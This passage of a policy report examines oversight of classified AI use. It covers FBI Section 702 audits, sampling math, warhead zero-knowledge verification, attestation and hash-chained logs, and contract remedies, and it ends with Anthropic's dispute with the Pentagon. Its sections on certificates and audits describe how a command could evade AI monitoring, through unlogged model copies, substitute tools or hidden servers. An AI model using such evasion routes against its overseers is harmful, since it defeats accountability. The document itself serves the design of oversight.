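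Walton and Bates had each approved a programme that did not operate as described. Their clearance gave them the right to see the facts, but they relied on someone inside the government to report the discrepancy. Once they knew, they could change the programme within weeks.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The Justice Department's auditors found few problems with the FBI's Section 702 searches until about 2016, when the number of improper searches began to rise. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one employee ran a long list of names with the same justification. One list named more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI employees also searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests and for members of Congress. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a reference article, counts more than 278,000 improper searches.

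Some employees did not know they were searching Section 702 data. The FBI's software included that data in searches unless the user opted out, because its designers had worried that someone would otherwise miss a threat. Training could only partly fix a problem caused by the software's default settings.

In 2018 the court found that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The violations continued for several more years. In 2021 the government reported that over three months the FBI had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, and the judge replied that this "strains credulity". A cleared judge who has read years of audits can recognise when a report of no searches is implausible, but an outsider who hears that the Pentagon has reviewed no autonomous weapons has much less to compare it with.

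The FBI and Congress changed both the rules and the software:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Users must give a reason before they read the results of a search for an American, but may pick it from a menu |
| June and August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve any batch job of 100 or more searches; from 2023, every batch job |
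| Autumn 2021 | Users must write out the facts behind a search in their own words |
| March 2022 | Searches for politicians or journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director |
| June 2023 | Repeated careless breaches can cost an employee access to the data |
| April 2024 | By statute, a lawyer or supervisor must approve nearly every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days |

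The number of searches fell sharply. *FBI Section 702 query violations* gives 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 and about 204,000 in the following year. Officials then stopped counting duplicates, which reduces the second figure to about 119,000. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) gives 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024. According to The Record, the FBI told Congress in March 2026 that the number had risen again, to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. It did not explain the increase.

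Accuracy improved too, though less steadily. The share of audited searches that failed the legal standard was about 1.8% in the court's April 2023 opinion, 4.2% a year later and 1.1% in September 2024. In the March 2025 opinion it was 0.9%, or 171 of 19,364 searches across 17 field offices. One office had 46 failures in 396 searches, or 11.6%. For the first year under the 2024 statute, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports 127 breaches in about 9,089 searches for Americans, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Only 68 of the breaches were searches that failed the legal standard, mostly because of typing errors or forgotten search limits.

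The software and approval rules probably account for much of the improvement. The FBI ran 51 batch jobs in the spring quarter of 2022 and none in the winter quarter of 2023–24, so one bad decision could no longer produce thousands of breaches. But several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they feared employees were now avoiding searches they should run. Nobody has measured how many threats, if any, the FBI missed as a result.

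### The dispute over the compliance rate

FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the FBI's searches were "over 99 percent compliant", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites a figure of 98.5% from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had lost its quorum the year before. Critics reply that these rates omit an unknown number of unrecorded searches.

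Those searches came from a filter. Suppose an FBI agent retrieves several thousand of a foreign target's messages. A menu lists everyone who corresponded with the target, and the agent clicks on an American's name to see only her messages. The FBI treated this as sorting the results of an earlier search. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024 and eventually concluded that each click was a new search, which needed a written reason, a lawyer's approval and an entry in the records. The FBI switched the filter off. The lawyers told the court that they lacked the historical data to determine whether the earlier searches had been proper.

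This resembles the relabelling of air strikes as self-defence, although here the label may have been an honest mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy stresses that officials did not at first regard the filter as a search, and says the FBI now records its use. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable and that nobody can take the reported improvement at face value.

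The 98.6% rate is good evidence about searches that employees labelled as involving an American, but the critics are right that it cannot be extended to the rest. If agents also ran 5,000 unrecorded searches and a fifth of them were improper, the overall rate would be 92%. If the unrecorded searches were proper as often as the recorded ones, it would stay at 98.6%. Both assumptions are invented, and nobody can choose between them from the surviving records.

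Smaller labelling errors also occur. For autumn 2024 the government reported 2,275 searches for Americans, and 56 cases in which someone had wrongly recorded such a search as not involving an American. The 56 are only the cases that reviewers found. The inspector general's staff did not re-examine individual searches and relied on the Justice Department's legal judgements. GAO (2026), reviewing a different FBI programme, reported the FBI's view that self-reporting probably undercounts breaches.

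The filter problem returned in 2026, when the court renewed the programme for a year on 17 March but the judge objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agencies must redesign the tools. The Justice Department appealed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Outsiders know of the ruling only because people with access told reporters. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, writes that the legal deadline for declassifying the ruling was 13 September and that it was still secret in mid-November.

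Some of the auditing has also weakened. The Justice Department's statutory duty to audit every search for an American had ended by 20 April 2026, though Patel says a "continuous double audit" goes on. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that the FBI closed its internal monitoring office in 2025. The inspector general says the office was merged into another division and lost its senior post. By either account, the FBI's auditors have lost some of their independence.

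### What an audit can find

The Justice Department could read every recorded search because there were only a few thousand a year. A military model may receive millions of requests, so an auditor would have to take a random sample. If a share f of the records are breaches, and the auditor recognises every breach, the chance of finding at least one in n sampled records is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one request in a thousand breaks a rule (f = 0.1%), an auditor with clearance who reads 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of finding at least one breach. Reading them takes about two working weeks at five minutes each. Reading 3,000 requests raises the chance to 95%.

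These figures depend on completeness, meaning that the records shown to an overseer cover every use. If only half of the breaches appear in the log, the chance of finding at least one in 1,000 records falls to about 39%. The auditor could make up for that by reading twice as many records. If none of the breaches appear, the chance is zero even if the auditor reads the entire log, and the auditor could not tell whether the users had been careful or had worked outside the log. The Justice Department was in that position with the FBI's filter until August 2024.

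The formula also assumes that breaches are spread evenly, but the field office with the 11.6% error rate accounted for more than a quarter of the failures reported in the 2025 opinion. An auditor who visited ten of the 17 offices, chosen at random, would have had about a 41% chance of missing it. A military auditor would therefore need a sample from every unit that uses the model, including the secret ones.

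Even a complete log is of limited use if the auditor cannot recognise a breach in it. An FBI search comes with a written reason, which a lawyer can compare with a fairly specific legal standard, but a prompt to a military model usually does not. Requiring officers to enter a purpose and an operation number would help, though it would take some time and cause some resentment.

### The expiry of Section 702

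Congress has always given Section 702 an end date, and the latest was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend the law for 18 months without changes. About 20 House Republicans and most Democrats blocked that extension over privacy concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). Congress extended the law to 30 April and then by another 45 days. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up a longer renewal that the House had passed. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) links the final failure to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The law lapsed at midnight on 12 June.

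The surveillance continued because the court's approval runs until March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might stop cooperating. In late November, supporters were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats took control of Congress. Opponents wanted to wait, hoping the new Congress would require warrants for searches about Americans.

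The end date did not stop the programme, but it let Congress add rules on searches in 2018 and 2024, when the agencies needed its votes for renewal. The Pentagon does not need a comparable vote to keep a commercial model on a secret network.

### Which of these safeguards military AI has

Judges could correct these programmes, belatedly, when the agencies had records complete enough to reconstruct what had happened and the government had to report its own breaches to a cleared outside body that could stop the programme. The records for the FBI's filter were missing, so nobody could find out which Americans it had affected.

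Military AI meets the first condition only in part. Platforms such as Palantir's probably log requests, but no published rule requires a complete log of AI model use on classified networks. The Senate committee's draft bill would require records of how autonomous weapons select targets, but not of most uses of a language model.

Pentagon policy requires personnel to report possible war crimes and questionable intelligence activities, and Congress receives notice of some operations. These requirements mostly concern unlawful acts or particular kinds of operation, so they probably would not cover a lawful use of AI that broke only a supplier's terms.

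Nobody outside the executive branch can halt a military AI deployment quickly, as the surveillance court can halt a surveillance programme. An inspector general can investigate but cannot order a commander to stop, and Congress usually has to wait for the next budget. American judges have generally refused to review military targeting decisions.

A judge would be far too slow to approve individual strikes, but a panel with access could oversee a targeting model the way a judge oversees surveillance under Section 702, by approving procedures once a year and then receiving reports of breaches. This would delay no single operation. The constitutional objection to a court for military AI is harder to answer, because the President commands the armed forces and federal courts decide disputes between parties. Congress could avoid part of that problem by giving the task to an independent agency,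 though a president might then claim the right to dismiss its members.

The procedures approved by the surveillance court already apply when an NSA analyst uses a model to search Section 702 data. But a model asked to summarise a foreigner's contacts might run dozens of searches that the analyst never typed, some of them on Americans. The statute defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve stored communications, so those searches would seem to count as queries. The dispute over the filters suggests that an agency might disagree, and a judge could settle the matter only if the system recorded the model's own searches.

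### Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

Some allied countries have permanent oversight bodies with very broad access to secret files:

| Country and body | Powers | Reach into military operations |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and inspectors examine how agencies use them | The Prime Minister can direct the commissioner to review the armed forces' intelligence activities; strikes are outside the remit |
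| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Can see almost everything except cabinet secrets, but only makes recommendations | Covers the national security and intelligence activities of the defence department and armed forces, but not combat as such |
| Netherlands: TIB and CTIVD | The TIB must approve certain intelligence powers in advance; the CTIVD inspects the services and, since 2024, can order them to stop some cyber operations | Covers the military intelligence service, but not the rest of the armed forces |

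The Canadian agency has the broadest remit of the three. It could examine a model that sorts intelligence for a targeting staff, but it could not order anyone to switch the model off. The Dutch bodies have stronger powers but cover a narrower field.

A Dutch case from 2020 shows what can fall outside that narrow remit. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, which gathered information from the internet about disinformation and social unrest, including about Dutch citizens. The unit belonged to the army and not to the military intelligence service, so the CTIVD did not normally supervise it. The newspaper NRC exposed the unit's work in November 2020, and the defence minister halted the data collection. A later inquiry found that the collection had no legal basis.

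## Proving compliance without revealing the deployment

Judges and inspectors can check a secret programme because they are allowed to read its files. Someone without that access might still be able to check one narrow claim about a secret system, for example that a model on a classified network never sent coordinates to a weapon. Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, because governments want to prove they are complying with a treaty without showing a rival how their weapons work.

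### Information barriers and managed access

American and Russian negotiators mostly avoided the problem by limiting deployed weapons, which sit on missiles, submarines and bombers that inspectors can count. Sometimes they also needed a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The pattern of neutrons from the warheads differed between the two types.

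To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, inspectors need much more detailed radiation data, which would reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it inside a closed box and shows only a green or a red light. The host must be able to trust that the box reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be able to trust that nobody has rigged the light to stay green. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues write in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that a trusted version has proved difficult to build, because either side could tamper with the electronics or use them to snoop.

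The light also shows only whether the criterion the parties agreed on has been met. If green means "at least this much plutonium", the host knows exactly how much it can remove without detection, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012).

Managed access relies on inspectors instead of a box. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Under it, IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear sites, normally with 24 hours' notice. A host can ask for restrictions, such as covering a machine, to protect sensitive or commercial information. But the restrictions must let inspectors obtain "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Iran gave inspectors managed access to some facilities under an interim deal of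 November 2013, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The United States accepted a version of the protocol but kept the right to refuse inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance. The Pentagon would very probably give the same reason for denying outsiders access to a targeting model.

### Comparing two warheads without learning their design

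A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with a host who claims that two bags hold the same number of marbles. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs to open and finds each pair equal. The host then pours one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and the inspector counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, unless the host rigged one pair and it happened to be the one she left closed, which had a one-in-ten chance. She can't work out how many marbles were in the bags because she doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

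The same three researchers applied this idea to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They had published the steps a year earlier, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*:

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, where it is likely to be genuine. Workers seal it and the warheads under test in containers.
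2. The two sides agree on a number, N_max. This is how many bubbles a detector would show if the neutron beam reached it with nothing in the way. The detectors are tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they contain no electronics to hack.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants to measure.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position, N_exp. In private, the host preloads each detector with the difference, N_pre = N_max − N_exp.
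5. The inspector decides which preloaded set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.
6. The beam passes through both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose N_max is 1,000 and a thick part of the warhead lets through only enough neutrons for 400 bubbles. The host preloads the detector with 600, so it finishes at about 1,000, like every other detector. The inspector could have predicted that result, so she learns nothing about the design.

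Now suppose the test item is a fake that produces 550 bubbles at the same position. With the honest preload of 600, the total is 1,150. Random noise is about 32 bubbles (the square root of 1,000), so the excess is nearly five times the noise. The host could hide the fake by preloading 450, but only if that detector ends up behind the fake. Behind the genuine reference, it would finish at 850. Because the inspector decides where each detector goes after the host has prepared them, the host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round and about a 3% chance of escaping it in all five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

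Philippe and colleagues generalised this to several items. Suppose there are n objects including the reference, and noise hides a mismatch with probability β. For a host who fakes everything except the reference and preloads to match, the chance of escaping one round is at most

1/n + (1 − 1/n) β.

The first term is the chance that the inspector happens to put the only honest preload behind the only honest warhead. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.19, and it falls below 1% after three independent rounds.

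They also tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, using seven detectors. The genuine arrangement gave the expected flat result. They tried four altered arrangements and clearly detected three. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was borderline, because a genuine object would have produced a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time. No warhead or nuclear material was involved.

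*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 Sandia National Laboratories review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, praised the inspector's late choice but found serious practical difficulties. The method shows only that the objects match. If nobody can vouch for the reference, the objects "could also all be statistically equivalent to an empty container". Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so repeating it is slow. A failed test also exposes part of the secret preload, even if the cause was a slightly misaligned container. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the search for an optimal method as unfinished.

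### Attestation, sealed logs and private checks

Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can validate, and that nobody has a comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. But a model is easier to identify than a warhead, because copies of a model file are identical while warheads of the same type differ slightly.

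Attestation, cryptographic evidence from hardware that a stated program or model is the one running, makes use of this. It depends on a hash function, H, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A typical check has four steps:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprints of the approved model and its filters.
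2. The server's chip calculates the fingerprints of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs them, together with a fresh random number, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprints.

An outsider cannot send a random number into a classified network, but both sides could take one from a public source, such as a lottery draw, and an official could carry the signed answer out. This would show whether the Pentagon was running the exact model version that OpenAI had registered. Someone would still have to test how often that version refuses requests.

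A tamper-evident log records what the model was asked to do. Each entry might contain the time, the account, the prompt, the answer and any other program that the model called. The logging software then calculates

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i),

so that every value depends on the new record and on all the earlier ones. If someone deletes the 500th record from a log of 10,000, every value from the 500th onwards changes. Once an outsider holds the last value of the day, nobody can alter that day's records without breaking the match. The value itself has a fixed length and reveals neither the content of the requests nor their number, as long as each record includes some random text to defeat guessing.

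An outsider could learn something about the hidden records in two ways. A published program could read the log inside attested hardware and release only a signed count, acting as an information barrier in software. Alternatively, the log's owner could produce a zero-knowledge proof that a log matching the published values exists and that the program returns a certain count when run on that log. The proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware, but it takes much more computing. Marleau and colleagues wrote in 2015 that even a proof about a single hash could take hours or days. Cryptographers have since made such proofs far faster, and simple counts over large logs now look practical. Proving that a large language model produced a particular answer is still much slower than running the model.

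### A worked example: thirty sealed values and a certificate

Suppose a command runs a model on a Secret network. The model can call a dozen tools, such as a map and a search engine for reports. One of them, tool F, passes coordinates to a weapon's control system, and the rules forbid the model from calling it. Every evening in June, an official sends one sealed 64-character value to a researcher without a clearance. On 1 July, the researcher receives a certificate that covers all 30 values, with the result "calls to tool F: 0".

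The researcher can check the certificate on a laptop. If it passes, and if the hash function is sound and the proof (or the chip) is trustworthy, she knows only that a log exists that matches all 30 values, that no record in it names tool F, and that nobody altered a day's records after she received that day's value.

This result is modest, but it limits what the command can do later. Suppose an officer discovers on 20 June that the model called tool F on 9 June. Without the sealed values, he could delete the record. Because the values are sealed, the command must either issue a certificate with a count of one or issue none, and the researcher will notice if no certificate arrives.

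The sealed values would also help investigators who have access. An inspector general who obtains the log a year later could recalculate the chain and see whether any record has gone missing since June. The Senate staff who studied the CIA's detention programme had no comparable way to check the files the agency gave them.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only one log, so its greatest weakness is that the log may not include every use of the model. Omissions on a single server are easy to prevent. The approved software can record each request before passing it to the model, and the chip can attest that the server is running that software. But the command could still run a second copy of the model on another server without disclosing it.

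IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities every year but almost entirely missed an extensive covert weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The agency then began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms, it still promises only "credible" assurance, because it acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge" inspections of any facility, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, though no member appears ever to have requested one.

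A second copy of a model is easier to hide than a reactor, because it fits on a portable drive and can run on a few servers. One remedy would be to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips with logging software can decrypt them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of controlled deployment. But whoever holds the keys could refuse to approve a replacement server, and the Pentagon has already treated a supplier's possible control over its software as a threat. The Pentagon could also avoid these controls by giving a secret unit a different model, including one that anyone can download.

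Rules that depend on the meaning of a request are hard to verify. A program can count calls to tool F by name, but it cannot count unlawful requests, because their text may be identical to that of lawful ones. The program could check the purpose that the user entered, but this would not show that the stated purpose was the real one. An engineer could also build a tool G that does the same job as tool F, and the count of calls to tool F would stay at zero. To rule this out, an outsider would need a description of every tool, which is probably classified.

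The log also does not record how people use an answer after it appears on the screen. If an officer copies a target's coordinates by hand into the weapon's control system, the result may be the same as a call to tool F, but the certificate would still be accurate.

The researcher must also trust the chip and whoever wrote the checking program. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could forge an attestation, and a determined state might extract a key from a chip in its own building. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that commercial security designs are often too weak for high-stakes verification because manufacturers rush to release new chips. They also mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, which matters here because the NSA belongs to the department that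 the researcher is trying to check. Publishing the checking program's code would let experts look for errors, though they might miss a subtle one.

The command has good reasons to fear leaks. A daily count of requests could warn an enemy that an attack is coming. Even yes-or-no answers add up, since 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). A command might therefore accept one fixed question a month but refuse to let outsiders choose new ones. It would probably also want to see each result before releasing it. Glaser and Goldston suggested a similar safeguard for warheads. The inspector photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped, the host examines the detectors in private, and the inspector later compares them with the developed film. The daily values could serve the same purpose as the film. But if the command withheld a certificate, the researcher could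 not tell whether it did so to prevent a leak or to hide a breach.

### How far the technology has come

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, is the fullest recent survey of verification methods. It describes six layers of verification, each meant to work largely independently of the others. One is built into AI chips. Another taps the cables between chips, and a third uses separate sensors to measure things such as electricity use, so that inspectors can compare the power consumed with the declared work. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

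Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system. They expect cheats could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious version of the chip-based layer. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in or out. The processor could certify a claim about the chip's work or, if its owners chose, block work that broke a rule. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys. The design is a proposal, but its inventors are confident that some version is feasible. They consider its use inside weapons such as drones more speculative, because an army might swap the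 chip for an ordinary one once war began.

| Method | State of development | Main obstacle on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | On sale, but in April 2025 GPU versions did not yet cover work spread over several chips | The user controls the building and may be able to attack the chip |
| Tamper-evident logs | Mature; web browsers use a related method to check websites' certificates | No published rule requires them |
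| Proofs about logs | Practical for simple counts, slow for a model's own calculations | Most prohibitions concern purpose |
| Cable taps and power sensors | Mostly designs that need building and testing | Outsiders would have to place or trust equipment in secret sites |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | A design | Chips outside the scheme |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Secrecy law limits whom staff may tell |

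These proposals also assume different circumstances from a domestic check on classified use. Baker and colleagues have rival states in mind, and their methods cover thousands of chips running for months, whereas a secret unit might need only a few servers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors dismantle and test one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had sabotaged 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but the chance would fall to about 1% if it had sabotaged only ten, which would be enough for a small classified system. A researcher checking her own government also lacks a rival state's spies and can't threaten to leave a treaty.

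### A cleared auditor's public statement

A simpler solution is to let an independent person with full access examine the deployment and publish an unclassified statement, as inspectors general have done for secret surveillance. An auditor can investigate the questions that cryptographic methods handle worst by reading the tasking order behind a prompt, asking an officer what happened to the answer, and checking the next room for another server.

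The drawback is that the public has to take the auditor's word for it. The statement "We found the department's use of AI consistent with applicable law" would be worth very little, because a reader could not tell whether the auditor had examined a thousand prompts or a slide presentation. To be credible, a statement would need to cover at least the following:

- **Independence.** Someone outside the command appoints the auditor for a fixed term, and neither the command nor the supplier can dismiss the auditor or decide on later work.
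- **The exact question.** The auditor names the rule and explains how he or she interpreted its vague words, such as "surveillance" or "human oversight".
- **Coverage.** The statement gives the period, the share of known deployments examined and the method used to search for unknown ones, for example by comparing the list of systems with equipment purchases and network records.
- **Refusals.** It reports how many requests for records or access the department refused, even if it cannot describe them.
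- **Evidence and errors.** It gives the size of the sample, how the auditor drew it and how many breaches turned up.
- **Editing.** It discloses whether officials removed anything before publication, and the auditor may withdraw the statement if the cuts make it misleading.
- **A fixed date.** The auditor publishes on schedule, so that readers notice a missing statement.

The department could reasonably object to publishing some of these details. The number of deployments might help an enemy, so the public text may have to give a share or a range instead. Even a single refusal in an unacknowledged programme may reveal too much, so the auditor might have to combine it with refusals elsewhere. A complete version should go to the congressional committees, whose cleared staff could confirm that the public text is a fair summary.

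Even an honest auditor who checks only the log would miss any unlogged use, just as the FBI's auditors missed the searches made through its filter.

Sealed logs would make the auditor's work more reliable with little extra work. The command would release its daily values as in the example, and the auditor would choose which days to examine only after the month had ended. As in the warhead protocol, the late choice would prevent the unit from knowing in advance which days would be checked. Suppose that a unit left requests out of the log on six days in June, and that the auditor compares five randomly chosen days with the cloud provider's separate usage records. The auditor has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the six. If the auditor repeats this every month and the unit continues, the unit has only about a 3% chance of going undetected for three months.

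Someone other than the unit would have to supply the usage records, and those records would not cover servers that the cloud provider does not run. To check those servers, the auditor would need the right to visit unannounced and would need staff to be willing to reveal where the servers are.

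## What follows when a breach is found or a supplier refuses

Once an auditor, an engineer or a reporter has found a breach, someone has to stop the use or make the people responsible answer for it. The possible remedies are a technical block, a complaint under the contract, termination, a lawsuit, a cut in funds, and discipline or prosecution. Only the block is likely to work before the harm is done. In the largest public dispute over these limits so far, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, nobody had shown a breach, and Anthropic was penalized for refusing to drop its limits.

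### Blocks, complaints and termination

Suppose OpenAI's cleared staff notice that a military command is using a model to track several Americans, which they believe the contract forbids. The quickest remedy is to have the company's filters block the requests. Tillipman thinks such controls may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, but asks which contract term prevails if a filter blocks something that "any lawful use" permits. She infers from remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the government tolerates the filters but is not bound by them. Altman told employees he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon asked. The Pentagon might therefore get around a block by switching suppliers.

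OpenAI could also file a claim under the contract. An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, and the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. Under those rules, the company would submit its claim to the Pentagon's contracting officer, who normally has 60 days to decide but can take longer over large claims. It could then appeal to a specialised board or to the Court of Federal Claims, but would usually have to keep supplying the model in the meantime.

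The usual remedy is money, which suits a shipbuilder who wants payment for extra work. But here the Pentagon would have paid its bills, and the Americans under surveillance have no rights under the contract. A board or court can sometimes rule on what a clause means without awarding money, and that ruling would help in the next dispute. The contracting officer's decision would be due around 30 April at the earliest, and an appeal could easily outlast a two-year contract.

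Much of the Pentagon's AI work apparently runs under a different kind of contract, called an "other transaction" agreement. Congress allowed these agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid government work because of its paperwork. Neither the purchasing rulebook nor the Contract Disputes Act governs them. The two sides can include the usual dispute procedure but don't have to, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A supplier in a strong position could get better remedies than an ordinary contract provides, such as a right to suspend service immediately, while a weak one might get only a meeting with a senior official. According to Tillipman, Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, while OpenAI did not say what type of agreement it signed in February.

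A developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator may have no claim against the Pentagon. Claude ran on classified networks inside Palantir's software. Anthropic had an agreement with Palantir, and Palantir had its own contract with the Pentagon. A subcontractor normally cannot sue the government over a contract it did not sign, so if an officer broke Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic would have to complain to Palantir. Palantir would be reluctant to confront a major customer, and it might have promised the Pentagon broader use than Anthropic allowed. Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon might not help, because it may not have covered Palantir's platform.

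Terminating a contract prevents further misuse but does not remedy past misuse. The right to terminate is also unequal, because an ordinary government contract lets the government cancel whenever that is in its interest and gives the supplier no matching power. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

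### Lawsuits, funds and prosecution

A court may refuse to hear a supplier's lawsuit over a secret contract. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court rejected a claim for wages that President Lincoln had allegedly promised a Civil War spy, because hearing the case would expose the secret arrangement. The government could make the same argument if a supplier's model served a programme that the government does not acknowledge.

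Secrecy can also end a legal dispute over a public contract. In 1991 the Pentagon cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft that was late and over budget. Its builders argued that the government had withheld secret knowledge they needed. Judges could not examine that defence without exposing stealth technology, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the case was filed.

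Congress can withhold money faster than that. Its defence policy act of December 2025 held back a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. The strikes had begun in September. The sum was tiny by the Pentagon's standards, but a larger cut could have harmed the troops as well as the officials.

Discipline and prosecution apply to individuals. An officer does not commit an offence merely by breaking a supplier's policy. If the department wrote the same limit into a regulation, military law would let it punish disobedience, but no regulation containing the suppliers' limits appears to be public.

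If the use was a crime, the main obstacle to prosecution is time. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, but information stays classified for ten years by default. Murder has no time limit. Prosecutors can hold clearances, but someone still has to tell them about the crime. A trial may then require secret evidence. A 1980 statute lets a judge substitute unclassified summaries, but if these would be unfair to the defendant, the government has to reveal the evidence or risk losing the case.

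Exposure does not guarantee punishment either. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake after journalists investigated it, but did not discipline anyone.

### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic's usage limits until late 2025. While those limits were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next.

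That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the standard Hegseth made general policy in January. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two main ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made surveillance of Americans possible on a scale existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

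On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

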